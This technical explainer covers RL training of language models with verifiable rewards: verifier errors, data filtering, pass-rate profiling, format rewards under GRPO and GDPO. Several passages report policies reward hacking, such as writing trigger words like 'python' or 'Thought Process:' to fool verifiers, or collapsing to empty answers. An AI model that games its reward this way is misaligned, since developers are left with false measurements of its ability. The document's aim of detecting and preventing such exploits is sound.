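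False positives also harm training more than false negatives do. Rad and colleagues trained models to write code with $1-a-b$ fixed at 0.3. The final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

These gaps are small compared with those that can arise when the policy can trigger the error itself. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a verifier that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent in a clean run. When the trigger was an answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent, and when a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. An average error rate measured before training is unlikely to reveal this problem, because a policy that rarely writes the trigger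 at first will produce few false positives.

Training can also lead policies to exploit such triggers in real verifiers. Zhao and colleagues trained a policy with a language-model judge that tended to accept answers with a generic opening, and 94 per cent of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

*From Accuracy to Robustness* shows how little a good test result can mean. Its researchers used a small language model to give a second opinion on answers that the rules had rejected. They then fine-tuned that model for verification, which raised its precision on such answers from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. As a source of reward, however, the fine-tuned version was worse:

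| Source of reward | Average mathematics score, best checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Rules alone | 55.0 |
| Rules, then the original model | 57.3 |
| Rules, then the fine-tuned model | 55.6 |

The policy had learned to write patterns that the fine-tuned verifier wrongly marked as correct. In further tests, even empty characters or garbled text fooled every verifier that wrote out its reasoning first. Verifiers that gave a verdict directly were much harder to fool.

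The harm from false negatives is less visible. In training runs by Xu and colleagues, the rules wrongly rejected about 20 per cent of all rollouts. Early in training, they marked half of the prompts as having no correct rollout, when the true figure was 35 per cent, so about 15 per cent of the prompts gave no signal even though the policy had solved them at least once. According to Gupta and Joshi, correcting these verdicts with a small language model raised the final average from 51.8 to 54.5.

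How much a better verifier helps also depends on the data. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* compared training with rule-based and model-based rewards and found little difference on a dataset of mostly numerical answers, but a large one on answers that were complicated expressions.

### Testing references and labelling answers

A quick first check is to feed each reference answer to its own verifier as if the policy had written it. A reference that doesn't earn the full reward points to a fault in the verifier or the reference, or a mismatch between them. This check would catch a problem that Gupta and Joshi describe. In one audit, 61.9 per cent of the tests that language models had written for code repairs were defective and rejected the reference repair.

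A reference that passes may still be wrong. Wrong references affect 11 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a well-known set of programming tasks. Testing references also doesn't reveal false positives, so it makes sense to try some bad answers too, such as an empty string, a single colon, or a number that is off by one. One mathematics checker accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger.

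*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a way to automate these trials. Software generates many awkward answers and compares the verifier's verdicts with those of a stricter one. An answer that only the first verifier accepts is a possible exploit. The policy can find the same exploit through repeated rewards, without seeing the verifier's code. The paper also warns that a false-positive rate of zero on the generated answers doesn't rule out errors on others.

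Hand labels are still necessary because the stricter verifier can also be wrong. The labeller should sample from the policy's own answers and treat accepted and rejected answers separately. In the hard domain above, only 0.6 per cent of rejected answers are correct, although the verifier rejects one correct answer in ten. Someone who labels 100 rejected answers will probably find no errors and may conclude that false negatives are rare. To estimate $b$, the labeller first has to find enough correct answers, for example on prompts that the policy often solves. Even if the labeller finds no mistakes in a sample of 100 answers, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

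When people can check only a small sample by hand, language models can label the rest. Xu and colleagues counted a rejected answer as correct only if two language models both judged it correct, then checked 200 of these verdicts by hand and found one mistake.

Developers need labels, or some other outside judgement of correctness, to detect wrong answers that a verifier accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that, in general, what a developer observes during training with a fixed verifier isn't enough to detect them.

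Once developers know the error rates, they can also use them to adjust the update. Cai and colleagues tested two such corrections. One needs both error rates and becomes unstable as their sum approaches 1. The other needs only the false-negative rate, which the training software can estimate by having a small language model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers. The software must apply either correction after GRPO has computed the advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would otherwise cancel it. With real verifiers, the corrections improved on a rule-based reward by 1.2 to 2.8 points. Neither has been tested against errors that the policy can trigger.

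### Removing duplicates

Public training sets contain many of the same problems, so combining them often produces duplicates. Cheng and colleagues removed a question from Guru if its full text appeared inside another question, which cut the mathematics data by 27.2 per cent and the code data by 7.5 per cent. This rule misses reworded duplicates, but they chose it because looser measures of similarity flagged different problems that shared a template.

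Overlap with test sets is more serious, because a model can then score well by remembering answers rather than by having the skill being tested. Mehta and Chen (2026) describe a strict rule in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*. Before training on software tasks, they removed every task from any repository that appears in three coding benchmarks, even if the task was different. They also removed charts and documents that matched those in two of their other tests.

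Cleaning the reinforcement learning data doesn't remove the effect of test problems that were in a model's earlier training data. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reproduce the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8 per cent, according to work that Gupta and Joshi cite. For a model like Qwen2.5-Math-7B, only tests written after its training data was collected are safe.

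### Profiling pass rates

Pass-rate profiling means running one or more models several times on every prompt and recording how often the verifier accepts the answer. It shows which prompts are too easy or too hard to give a training signal, and it can expose faulty reference answers.

Guru's procedure is the most fully described. Cheng and colleagues ran a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a strong one from the Qwen3 family with 30 billion parameters, 16 times each on every example. They discarded an example if any of these conditions held:

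- The weak model succeeded at least 15 times out of 16, so there was little left to learn.
- The strong model never succeeded, which often means that the question is ambiguous, has a wrong reference or needs outside tools.
- The weak model succeeded more often than the strong one. Cheng and colleagues found that the reference was often wrong in such cases, and they suspect that the weak model had memorised the wrong answer.

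Two domains had an extra rule. In mathematics, where data was plentiful, they also dropped an example if the strong model succeeded at least 75 per cent of the time and led the weak one by no more than 6 successes in 16. In science, where both the data and the verifier were noisier, they dropped every example on which the strong model's lead was below 50 percentage points. Some invented cases show how the rules work together:

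| Weak model's successes | Strong model's successes | Most domains | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | Discard | Discard | Discard |
| 0 | 0 | Discard | Discard | Discard |
| 6 | 3 | Discard | Discard | Discard |
| 8 | 12 | Keep | Discard | Discard |
| 4 | 10 | Keep | Keep | Discard |
| 2 | 12 | Keep | Keep | Keep |

This filter cut the dataset from about 210,000 examples to 92,000. Science lost the largest share of its examples, falling from 31,700 to 3,600.

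The error formula helps explain why the science rule is sensible. A measured pass rate is $a + p(1-a-b)$, not $p$, so a prompt that the model never solves will have an expected measured pass rate of 10 per cent if $a = 0.1$. With 16 runs, it has an 81 per cent chance of at least one false success, in which case the second rule misses it. Subtracting one model's pass rate from the other's cancels $a$, provided that the verifier has the same error rates on both models. The measured gap is then the true gap multiplied by $1-a-b$, which makes it smaller than the true one. A large measured gap is therefore good evidence that the question can be learned, even with a noisy verifier.

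Sixteen runs give only a rough estimate of the pass rate, though. If the strong model's true pass rate is 5 per cent, it has a 44 per cent chance of failing all 16 runs, in which case the filter will discard a good hard question. The third rule is also imprecise. If both models have a true pass rate of 50 per cent, the weak one has a 43 per cent chance of scoring higher.

Cheng and colleagues tested what filtering does by training Qwen2.5-7B-Base for 200 steps on mathematics, once with the full data and once with the filtered, harder data:

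| Test | Domain | Unfiltered | Filtered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 75.8 | 78.6 | +2.8 |
| AMC | Mathematics | 52.1 | 58.4 | +6.3 |
| AIME24 | Mathematics | 15.8 | 21.7 | +5.9 |
| HumanEval | Code | 82.3 | 73.1 | −9.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Code | 11.1 | 10.7 | −0.4 |
| HiTab | Tables | 56.5 | 53.5 | −3.0 |
| MultiHiertt | Tables | 32.0 | 35.5 | +3.5 |

Filtering helped in mathematics but hurt on the easier tests in other domains. The loss on HumanEval is the most convincing, because accuracy also dropped sharply after about 100 steps of the filtered run. The changes on the two table tests are too small to support much of a conclusion, since the researchers used at most 200 questions per test during training. Still, a filter that helps in its own domain may be a poor choice for a model that also has to handle other tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest using a more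 balanced range of difficulty or adding data from the other domains.

### What NVIDIA discloses

Guru uses weak and strong models as stand-ins for the policy, while NVIDIA profiles with the model it is about to train. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA dropped prompts that the starting model always answered correctly and sorted the rest by difficulty. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* mentions "reward profiling before training" for the main run and reports that NVIDIA measured the difficulty of its agentic tasks with the step-120 checkpoint, from which it began training the agentic specialist.

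Other filters were specific to a domain. To teach image tool use, NVIDIA kept questions that are nearly impossible to answer without the tools. For a run on charts, documents and other images, it checked that the format of the reference answers suited the reward functions and removed exact duplicates from the second stage's data. In the financial domain, it assigned questions to supervised training or reinforcement learning based on their measured difficulty.

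The report's account of reinforcement learning doesn't give pass-rate thresholds for these filters, error rates for the verifiers, or the number of references that failed the format check. Another developer can copy the steps but can't tell how strict they were or how reliable the resulting rewards were.

### A short run on one domain

The last check is to train on the domain alone and see what changes. Mehta and Chen, of the data company Surge AI, did this with five of the company's datasets on Nemotron 3.5 Super. Each run trained a new *adapter*, a small set of added parameters, so all five runs started from the same model. The researchers then compared each adapter with the original model on the same tasks and gave a 95 per cent interval for every gain.

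The first check is whether performance rises along with the reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a run with incomplete tests for code in which the training reward rose by 8.4 points more than it should have, while accuracy on separate problems barely changed. The separate measure should also use a different grader from the one used in training. Mehta and Chen's document adapter raised the score on a set of questions about PDF files from 10.4 to 24.2 per cent, but the same language model, with the same instructions, graded both the training and the test. Some of that gain could come from learning what this grader scores highly. The test also needed auditing, because 49 of its criteria were broken. With those removed and another 27 graded under clearer instructions, the trained model scored 31.0 per cent.

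The document adapter gained 8.0 points on AutomationBench, a more independent test that scores office tasks with fixed programs rather than a model judge. But the share of tasks in which the model broke at least one rule also rose, from 34.7 to 40.0 per cent. Such a side effect would be hard to trace to the document data if the model were trained on many domains at once.

A gain in a pilot run doesn't prove that the reward is sound. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 points with correct ones. Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped, and other model families gained little or got worse with them. A pilot on a model like Qwen2.5-Math-7B needs a second run with random rewards for comparison.

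A short pilot run can also miss a flaw in the reward. Against one judge that Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly by settling on empty answers within about 170 steps. A single pilot would have had an even chance of missing the problem, and in other experiments the policy took more than 400 steps to find the flaw. A pilot of 100 steps can reveal a broken parser or a reward that never changes, but even if a domain passes, the policy may still learn to exploit its verifier later.

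## Combining accuracy and format rewards

A verifier can only score an answer it can find. If a mathematics checker looks for the final answer in a box and a rollout ends with "so the result is 12", the checker returns 0 even when 12 is right. Similarly, a tool call with a missing bracket fails because the software can't parse it. Developers also want some structure that the verifier doesn't need, such as tags that let an application hide the reasoning from the user.

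A format reward gives the policy credit for getting this structure right. But structure is usually much easier to learn than the task itself, and GRPO's updates can end up improving the structure instead of performance on the task.

### Four designs

Let $a$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let $f$ be 1 if the output has the required format and 0 if it doesn't. There are four common ways to turn the two into one reward $R$:

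- **Accuracy only:** $R = a$. Format matters only where the verifier needs it to find the answer.
- **Weighted sum:** $R = a + wf$, where $w$ is the weight of the format reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's equal weighting corresponds to $w = 1$.
- **Gate:** $R = a(1 + wf)$. The policy earns the format bonus only if the answer is also correct.
- **Penalty:** $R = a$ if the output is well formed, and $R = -p$ if it is malformed.

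With $w = 0.5$ and $p = 1$, they score the four possible outcomes as follows:

| Design | Correct, well formatted | Correct, malformed | Wrong, well formatted | Wrong, malformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gate | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The "correct, malformed" column applies only when the verifier can find the answer despite the formatting error, for example when the answer is boxed but a reasoning tag is missing. A stricter gate, $R = af$, gives such a response a reward of 0.

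### A weight that cancels

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a problem. All eight are wrong, but five are well formatted. The weighted sum gives those five a reward of $w$ and the other three 0, so the mean is $0.625w$. The well-formatted answers lie $0.375w$ above the mean and the malformed ones $0.625w$ below it. The standard deviation is about $0.518w$. The advantages are therefore

$$\frac{0.375w}{0.518w} \approx 0.72 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{-0.625w}{0.518w} \approx -1.21$$

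The weight cancels. A developer who sets $w$ to 0.01 to keep format in the background gets the same update in this group as one who sets it to 1. (If the algorithm didn't divide by the standard deviation, a weight of 0.1 would give advantages of only about 0.04 and −0.06.)

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so rewarding a wrong solution for its format can make the wrong steps more probable along with the tags. Much of this effect averages out over many groups, because wrong steps appear in malformed answers too. But it doesn't average out for behavior that correlates with good format. For instance, a quick guess is more likely than a long attempt to reach its closing tag before the token limit, so a format reward can teach the policy to guess.

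A format penalty has the same problem. Subtracting $w$ from the rewards of malformed outputs is the same as adding $w$ to those of well-formed ones and then subtracting $w$ from every reward, and GRPO removes any constant when it subtracts the mean. In the group above, a penalty of 1 gives five rewards of 0 and three of −1, and the advantages are again 0.72 and −1.21.

If a gate gives the format reward only to correct answers, eight wrong answers all receive a reward of 0 and the group leaves the policy unchanged. The format weight still cancels when all eight answers are correct and five are well formatted, but the update then only favors some correct answers over others, which is much less dangerous.

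A gate's safety takes extra computation, because the policy learns nothing from groups with no correct answer. If the policy solves 5 per cent of problems, about 66 per cent of groups of eight contain no correct answer. The share would be higher for ORLM, a model trained by other researchers to formulate optimisation problems, on the benchmark in *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 132 textbook problems about making decisions over several periods, each with a single numerical answer. ORLM solved 0.8 per cent of them on average, and given ten attempts it solved 8.3 per cent at least once. If GRPO were used to train ORLM on these problems in groups of ten, about 92 per cent of the groups would contain no correct answer. With a weighted sum, ORLM would learn only format from those groups.

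Zhou and colleagues trained their own 7-billion-parameter model on worked examples before reinforcement learning, and they found this stage crucial. The finished model solved a little over 61 per cent of the problems on average. Worked examples teach the format and some of the task, so when reinforcement learning starts, the verifier can already find the policy's answers and sometimes accept them.

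Verma (2026) recommends a similar order in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs on one or a few processors. Developers should start with supervised training, turn to partial credit if the reward stays at zero, and gate the reward on correctness if the policy starts to exploit a reward with several parts. When the reward is stuck at zero, Verma first checks the variance within groups, the program that extracts the answer, and the format reward.

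Developers can also bypass the formula to discourage malformed output without rewarding wrong answers for good formatting. The training software could compute advantages from accuracy alone, then give every malformed rollout a fixed negative advantage, such as −3. In the group of eight wrong answers, the five well-formatted ones would get 0 and the three malformed ones −3. No later step would rescale the penalty, so developers would directly control its size. They would need to choose it carefully, because the ordinary formula can't give an advantage below about −2.47 in a group of eight.

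### Choosing the weight when some answers are correct

The weight does matter in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Take eight rollouts again, this time with one answer that is correct and well formatted, four that are wrong but well formatted, and three that are wrong and malformed. The advantages under a weighted sum are:

| Format weight | Correct, well formatted | Wrong, well formatted | Wrong, malformed |
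|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.47 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 0.1 | 2.45 | −0.24 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.14 | 0.13 | −0.88 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 0.35 | −1.06 |

Somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, the wrong but well-formatted answers go from a negative to a positive advantage. To find the point, let $c$ be the number of correct answers in the group and $m$ the number of malformed ones. A wrong, well-formatted answer earns $w$, and this is above the group's mean whenever

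$$w \times m > c$$

Here that means $w > 1/3$. With equal weights, the update reinforces well-formatted wrong answers whenever malformed answers outnumber correct ones, which is likely early in training. With $w = 0.1$, this happens only when malformed answers outnumber correct ones by more than ten to one. A small weight therefore helps, but not in groups with no correct answer.

The same formula shows that the problem shrinks as the policy learns the format. Once every rollout follows the format, $m$ is zero and the format reward has no effect in any group.

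### Training on format alone

In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how much a format reward alone can improve a model. They trained each model once with a reward for correct answers and once with a reward that ignored the reference answers. The second reward was 1 if the output had the right format, including a final answer that the algebra library SymPy could read as valid mathematics, so a correctly formatted answer of 0 would earn the reward on every problem. Each training step used 128 problems with eight rollouts each.

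Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached almost the same accuracy with format-only rewards as with correctness rewards during roughly the first 15 steps, which produced about 85 per cent of the total improvement. The format-only run had barely improved further after 100 steps. Its final average over three mathematics tests was 51.6, compared with 53.0 for the run with correctness rewards and 36.6 for the model before training.

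Xin and colleagues attribute the stall to the fact that a correct format is necessary for a correct answer but not sufficient. The arithmetic of GRPO also makes a stall hard to avoid. When 98 per cent of rollouts are well formatted, only about 15 per cent of groups of eight contain both outcomes, and the rest have zero variance, so the policy loses most of its signal once it has mastered the format. This may also have protected the run from worse behaviour, because a policy that already earns the full reward gains nothing by switching to answering 0.

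Adding a reward for answers of moderate length, given only when the format was right, ended the stall. The average score rose to 56.8, higher than in the run with correctness rewards. However, one of the three tests has only 30 questions, and two extra correct answers on it account for more than half of the difference between the two runs.

### When better format looks like better reasoning

The format-only run raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.8 points, although the reward did not depend on whether answers were right. In the experiment described earlier, random rewards raised this model's score by almost as much, 21.4 points. In either case, someone could easily conclude from the test scores alone that the model had become better at mathematics.

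Suppose a model works out the right answer to 60 per cent of problems but puts only half of its answers in a box, and the grader counts only boxed answers. If boxing is unrelated to correctness, measured accuracy is 30 per cent. Training that raises the share of boxed answers to 95 per cent then raises measured accuracy to 57 per cent, even if the model can't solve any new problems.

The results for other models fit this explanation. All of the scores below come from Xin and colleagues, who used the same prompt template for every model:

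| Model | MATH-500 before training | After format-only training | After correctness training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base | 1.0 | 27.4 | 22.4 |
| OctoThinker-8B, based on Llama 3.1 | 31.0 | 59.0 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.4 | 63.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8 | 72.6 | 74.6 |
| Mathstral-7B, from Mistral | 51.4 | 52.0 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 76.2 | 80.4 | 80.6 |

Format training raised DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base's score from 1.0 to 27.4 per cent without any information about which answers were correct. The model almost certainly had much of the necessary mathematical ability already but couldn't present its answers in a form the test accepted. Its initial score may have been especially low because the template came from the Qwen models. Mathstral-7B, by contrast, gained only 0.6 points from format training but 10.4 from correctness rewards, so most of that 10.4-point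 gain must come from something other than format.

Format-only training also accounts for less of the improvement on harder tests. The Llama-based model averaged 30.4 over all three tests after format-only training and 38.7 after correctness training. On the test of 30 competition problems, it solved one after format-only training and five after correctness training.

Xin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that a model gained during pretraining. Their experiment supports this for the first 15 steps on models with a lot of mathematics in their training data. The evidence is weaker for later steps, where correctness rewards did better for most of the models, and the experiment doesn't cover the much longer runs that developers now use.

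The effect can carry over to other domains. After format-only training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 32.8 on a test of predicting what a Python program prints, up from 27.5. With the length reward added, it scored 57.6, while the run with correctness rewards fell to 20.9. Neither the training data nor the rewards taught the model about Python. The gains most likely came from the model getting better at finishing and presenting its answers, though the scores alone can't prove this.

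To compare a model fairly before and after training, developers can first count how many of the untrained model's answers the verifier can extract, and have a more flexible judge, such as a language model, grade the rest. They can also put a few correctly formatted examples in the prompt before measuring the starting score. If most of the gain disappears after these corrections, the policy mainly learned how to present its answers. Logging accuracy and format separately during training also helps, because a rising total can hide falling accuracy. Verma mentions one run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

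### Malformed steps in agent tasks

Format matters more when a model uses tools over many steps, because one malformed call can ruin the whole rollout. If each step has a 3 per cent chance of a format error, about 22 per cent of eight-step rollouts contain at least one.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a penalty to deal with this in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They had a language model write 1,000 simulated services, such as online shops and booking systems, each with its own database and tools. They then trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 3,315 tasks from 526 of these services, with 16 rollouts per task and at most 20 turns per rollout.

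Software checks the format at every step, and a malformed step ends the rollout with a reward of −1. If the rollout ends normally, a language model grades it using the transcript and a report of database changes. The reward is 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 for a failure. Errors in the simulated service also end the rollout, but with a reward of 0, so the policy isn't punished for them as it is for malformed steps.

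The researchers compared this with a run that had no format reward:

| | With the format rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Format errors | Quickly fell to a low level | Still above 20 per cent after 50 steps |
| Task completion | Higher | Levelled off below 40 per cent |
| Average time per rollout | About 27 per cent shorter | – |

Some of the time saved comes directly from stopping bad rollouts early, which a developer could do without penalizing them. The fall in errors is harder to explain this way, and it contrasts with Xin and colleagues' results, where correctness rewards taught the format as quickly as format rewards did. A reward for completed tasks may do little to teach some of the rules here because they have little to do with success. For example, every message must contain reasoning, and the model must request the list of tools exactly once, before doing anything else.

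In GRPO, this penalty works like a weighted sum with a weight of 1. Suppose that two of 16 rollouts complete the task, eight fail without a format error and six are malformed. Their advantages are 1.83, 0.37 and −1.10 respectively, so the update makes the eight correctly formatted failures more probable. This was tolerable in Wang and colleagues' work because format errors soon became rare, but the same rule would be riskier in a task where format errors persist.

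In rollouts with more than one turn, the rule requires the policy to make at least one successful tool call after it asks for the list. As a side effect, a policy that finds nothing suitable on the list and tells the user so gets −1, even if declining was the right response.

Wang and colleagues suspect that a format rule requiring tool use explains a weak result on the hallucination tests in BFCLv3, a tool-calling benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on these tests fell from 76.4 to 70.8, while its overall score rose from 53.8 to 65.9. The evidence is mixed, since the smaller model lost only 0.2 points and the larger one, which trained for fewer steps, gained 0.4. The training tasks also included no cases in which the model should refuse, so the format rule may not be the only cause. Still, a requirement to use a tool governs behaviour, and treating it as a matter of format can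 do harm.

### Rules that are too strict

In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the details of a format rule can determine whether training works. They trained a model on mathematics problems with many prompt templates instead of one. Some templates call for tagged reasoning, some for free text, and some for a section in which the model checks its work. Each problem gets a random template, which is used for the whole group of answers, so GRPO compares only answers to the same instructions.

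Each template has its own format reward, usually a simple count. If a template requires four tags, each tag that appears exactly once earns a quarter of the reward. The program doesn't check the order of the tags, because the policy learned the right order anyway. Free-text templates always earn a format reward of 1. This keeps the reward scales consistent but doesn't affect training, because GRPO removes the constant.

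The researchers also tried a stricter rule, which withheld the format reward if the model wrote more than 70 characters after its boxed answer. They wanted to stop the policy from continuing with gibberish, but the rule could cause training to collapse early and greatly reduce accuracy. Lu and colleagues give no figures for this comparison. More generally, they report that simple sums often worked best and that complicated conditions could reduce accuracy.

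The paper doesn't explain how the rule caused the collapse. The cause may be the same effect seen with DeepSeek-R1's language score. If all eight answers in a group are correct and one ends with an 80-character sentence of explanation, that answer gets an advantage of −2.47, even though the extra sentence makes it no less useful.

The policy can satisfy loose rules without doing what they were meant to encourage. In the templates that ask the model to check its work, part of the format reward depends on opening a section with "Let's verify step by step", whether or not any checking follows. Lu and colleagues dropped these templates when training a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 because they slightly lowered accuracy and could make the model, which already questioned itself often, do so excessively.

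### The case for dropping format rewards

If the verifier can only score boxed answers, an accuracy reward already rewards using the box. In the first 15 steps of the experiment by Xin and colleagues, the run with correctness rewards learned the format without a separate format reward, which suggests that an accuracy reward is often enough. Leaving out the format reward also removes the risk of reinforcing wrong answers for being well formatted, and it gives the policy one less rule to exploit.

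A format reward can give a base model a signal more often than an accuracy reward does, but both are slow to start if the model rarely uses the required format. Base models have only learned to predict text and often ignore instructions. Suppose that one can solve 40 per cent of problems but boxes only 20 per cent of its answers. If the two are unrelated, 8 per cent of its answers are both correct and readable by the verifier. About 49 per cent of groups of eight answers then give an accuracy signal, while about 83 per cent would give a format signal. If the model boxes only 2 per cent of its answers, these figures fall to about 6 and 15 per cent.

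The results for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base are consistent with this argument, since format-only training raised its MATH-500 score more than correctness training did. But correctness training did better on another of the three tests, and the averages were almost the same, at 13.2 and 13.1. The results show that a format reward can get such a model started, but not that it works better than an accuracy reward alone.

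Format penalties can harm a base model that follows instructions poorly. For example, one of four rollouts might have the correct answer but lack a reasoning tag, while the other three are wrong but perfectly formatted. If malformed output always scores −1, the correct rollout gets an advantage of −1.5 and each wrong one gets 0.5, so the update makes the correct answer less likely. A weighted sum that gives format a weight of 0.1 would instead give the correct rollout an advantage of 1.5, provided that the verifier can still read its answer. For such a model, it is safer to let the verifier accept answers in several forms, or to teach the format with examples first, than to start with a harsh penalty.

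The strongest evidence for keeping a format reward comes from training with formats that the model doesn't need in order to answer correctly. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on their mixture of templates with the accuracy reward alone, the policy largely ignored the format instructions and wrote free text. Accuracy was also consistently lower than in the run with format rewards, and training collapsed after about 1,500 steps, while the run with format rewards kept improving for more than 2,000. The format rewards probably helped by keeping the answers varied, and ordinary runs with a single template collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, so this result doesn't show that format rewards stabilise training in general.

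A developer who needs a format reward only at the start can remove it later, but with GRPO, gradually lowering its weight doesn't phase it out in every group. Going from 1 to 0.1 and then to 0.01 weakens the format reward in groups with both right and wrong answers, but has no effect in groups where every answer is wrong. To stop those groups from training the policy on format, the developer has to set the weight to exactly zero or switch to a gate.

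## Adding several rewards for the same answer

Training often rewards an answer for more than accuracy and format. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) scores each Python program on seven things: its format, whether its syntax is valid, whether it compiles, whether it runs without errors, whether it passes every test, how closely its structure matches a reference solution, and how fast it runs. The usual way to train on several rewards is to combine them in a weighted sum, from which GRPO computes the advantage.

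In *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that it is wrong to add the rewards before normalising them. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward separately and then adds them. This solves some problems with the sum but creates new ones.

### What the total leaves out

Suppose four rollouts each receive two rewards, $r_1 = (1,0,0,0)$ for passing the tests and $r_2 = (0,1,1,0)$ for being short. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives advantages of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The only program that passes the tests gets the same advantage as the two short programs that fail them.

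GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so two rollouts with totals of 0 and 1 get the same advantages as two with totals of 0 and 2. Liu and colleagues argue that a rollout that earns both rewards should produce a stronger update than one that earns only one. Removing the division would restore this difference, but rollouts with equal totals would still get equal advantages.

A tie can be reasonable. Equal weights mean that passing the tests and being short are worth the same, so GRPO follows the developer's choice when it treats them that way. The sum is harder to defend when the rewards vary by different amounts, because the weights then don't describe how much each reward matters.

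In the tool-calling task in *GDPO*, correctness scores run from −3 to 3 while the format reward is 0 or 1, so the format reward has little effect despite its equal weight. If four rollouts have correctness scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3 and only the first breaks the format, GRPO's advantages are 1.01, 0.56, −0.34 and −1.24. Without the format reward, they would be 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16.

Conflicting rewards cause another problem. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains that they can nearly cancel in the total, which leaves a tiny standard deviation and turns noise into large advantages. For example, if $r_1 = (1,0,1,0)$ and $r_2 = (0,1,0,0.9)$, the totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, so the last rollout gets an advantage of −1.5 for a total only 0.1 below the others.

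The developer can't always fix this with weights, because normalisation cancels a reward's weight when only that reward varies within a group. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) demonstrates this with agents that earn an extra reward for predicting what will happen next. The weight on this reward varied tenfold across training runs, but the reward's influence after normalisation showed no trend with the weight, and every run collapsed.

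### GDPO step by step

GDPO computes the advantage in three steps:

1. For each reward $k$, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation, which gives rollout $j$ a separate advantage $A_k^{(j)}$. A reward that is the same for the whole group contributes zero.
2. Multiply each of these by its weight and add them: $A_{\text{sum}}^{(j)} = w_1A_1^{(j)} + \dots + w_nA_n^{(j)}$.
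3. Subtract the mean of $A_{\text{sum}}$ over every rollout in the batch, and divide by its standard deviation over the batch.

Here are the first two steps for the working program and the three failures, with equal weights:

| Rollout | Rewards | GRPO advantage | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | GDPO, before step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1.50 | −0.87 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
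| 3 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | −1.5 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −1.37 |

The working program now has the largest advantage, but only because passing the tests was rarer in this group than being short. If two programs had passed and only one had been short, the short one would have had the largest advantage. In effect, GDPO replaces each weight $w_k$ with $w_k/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$ in the group, so the relative weight of two rewards changes from one prompt to the next.

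The third step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Each group's advantages already sum to zero, so the batch mean is zero and the step only divides every advantage by the same number. Liu and colleagues found that runs without this step occasionally failed to converge.

Because the whole batch shares this divisor, a reward with a small weight keeps a small effect. In the earlier group of eight wrong answers, five of them well formatted, GRPO gives the well-formatted answers an advantage of 0.72 and the others −1.21, for any format weight. With a weight of 0.01, GDPO gives them 0.007 and −0.012 before the third step. The weight would cancel in GDPO too only if format were the only reward that varied anywhere in the batch.

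GDPO also removes the noise in the example with totals of 1, 1, 1 and 0.9. Its advantages before the third step are about 0.00, 0.09, 0.00 and −0.09.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), users of Hugging Face's TRL library can turn on the method by setting `multi_objective_aggregation` to `"normalize_then_sum"` and listing the reward weights.

### When the normalised rewards cancel

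Liu and colleagues also say that GDPO can get a signal from groups in which every total is the same. Their example has three rollouts with $r_1 = (1,1,0)$ and $r_2 = (0,0,1)$. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives zero advantages, and the paper states that GDPO would give non-zero ones. The normalised rewards are

$$A_1 = (0.58,\ 0.58,\ -1.15) \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_2 = (-0.58,\ -0.58,\ 1.15)$$

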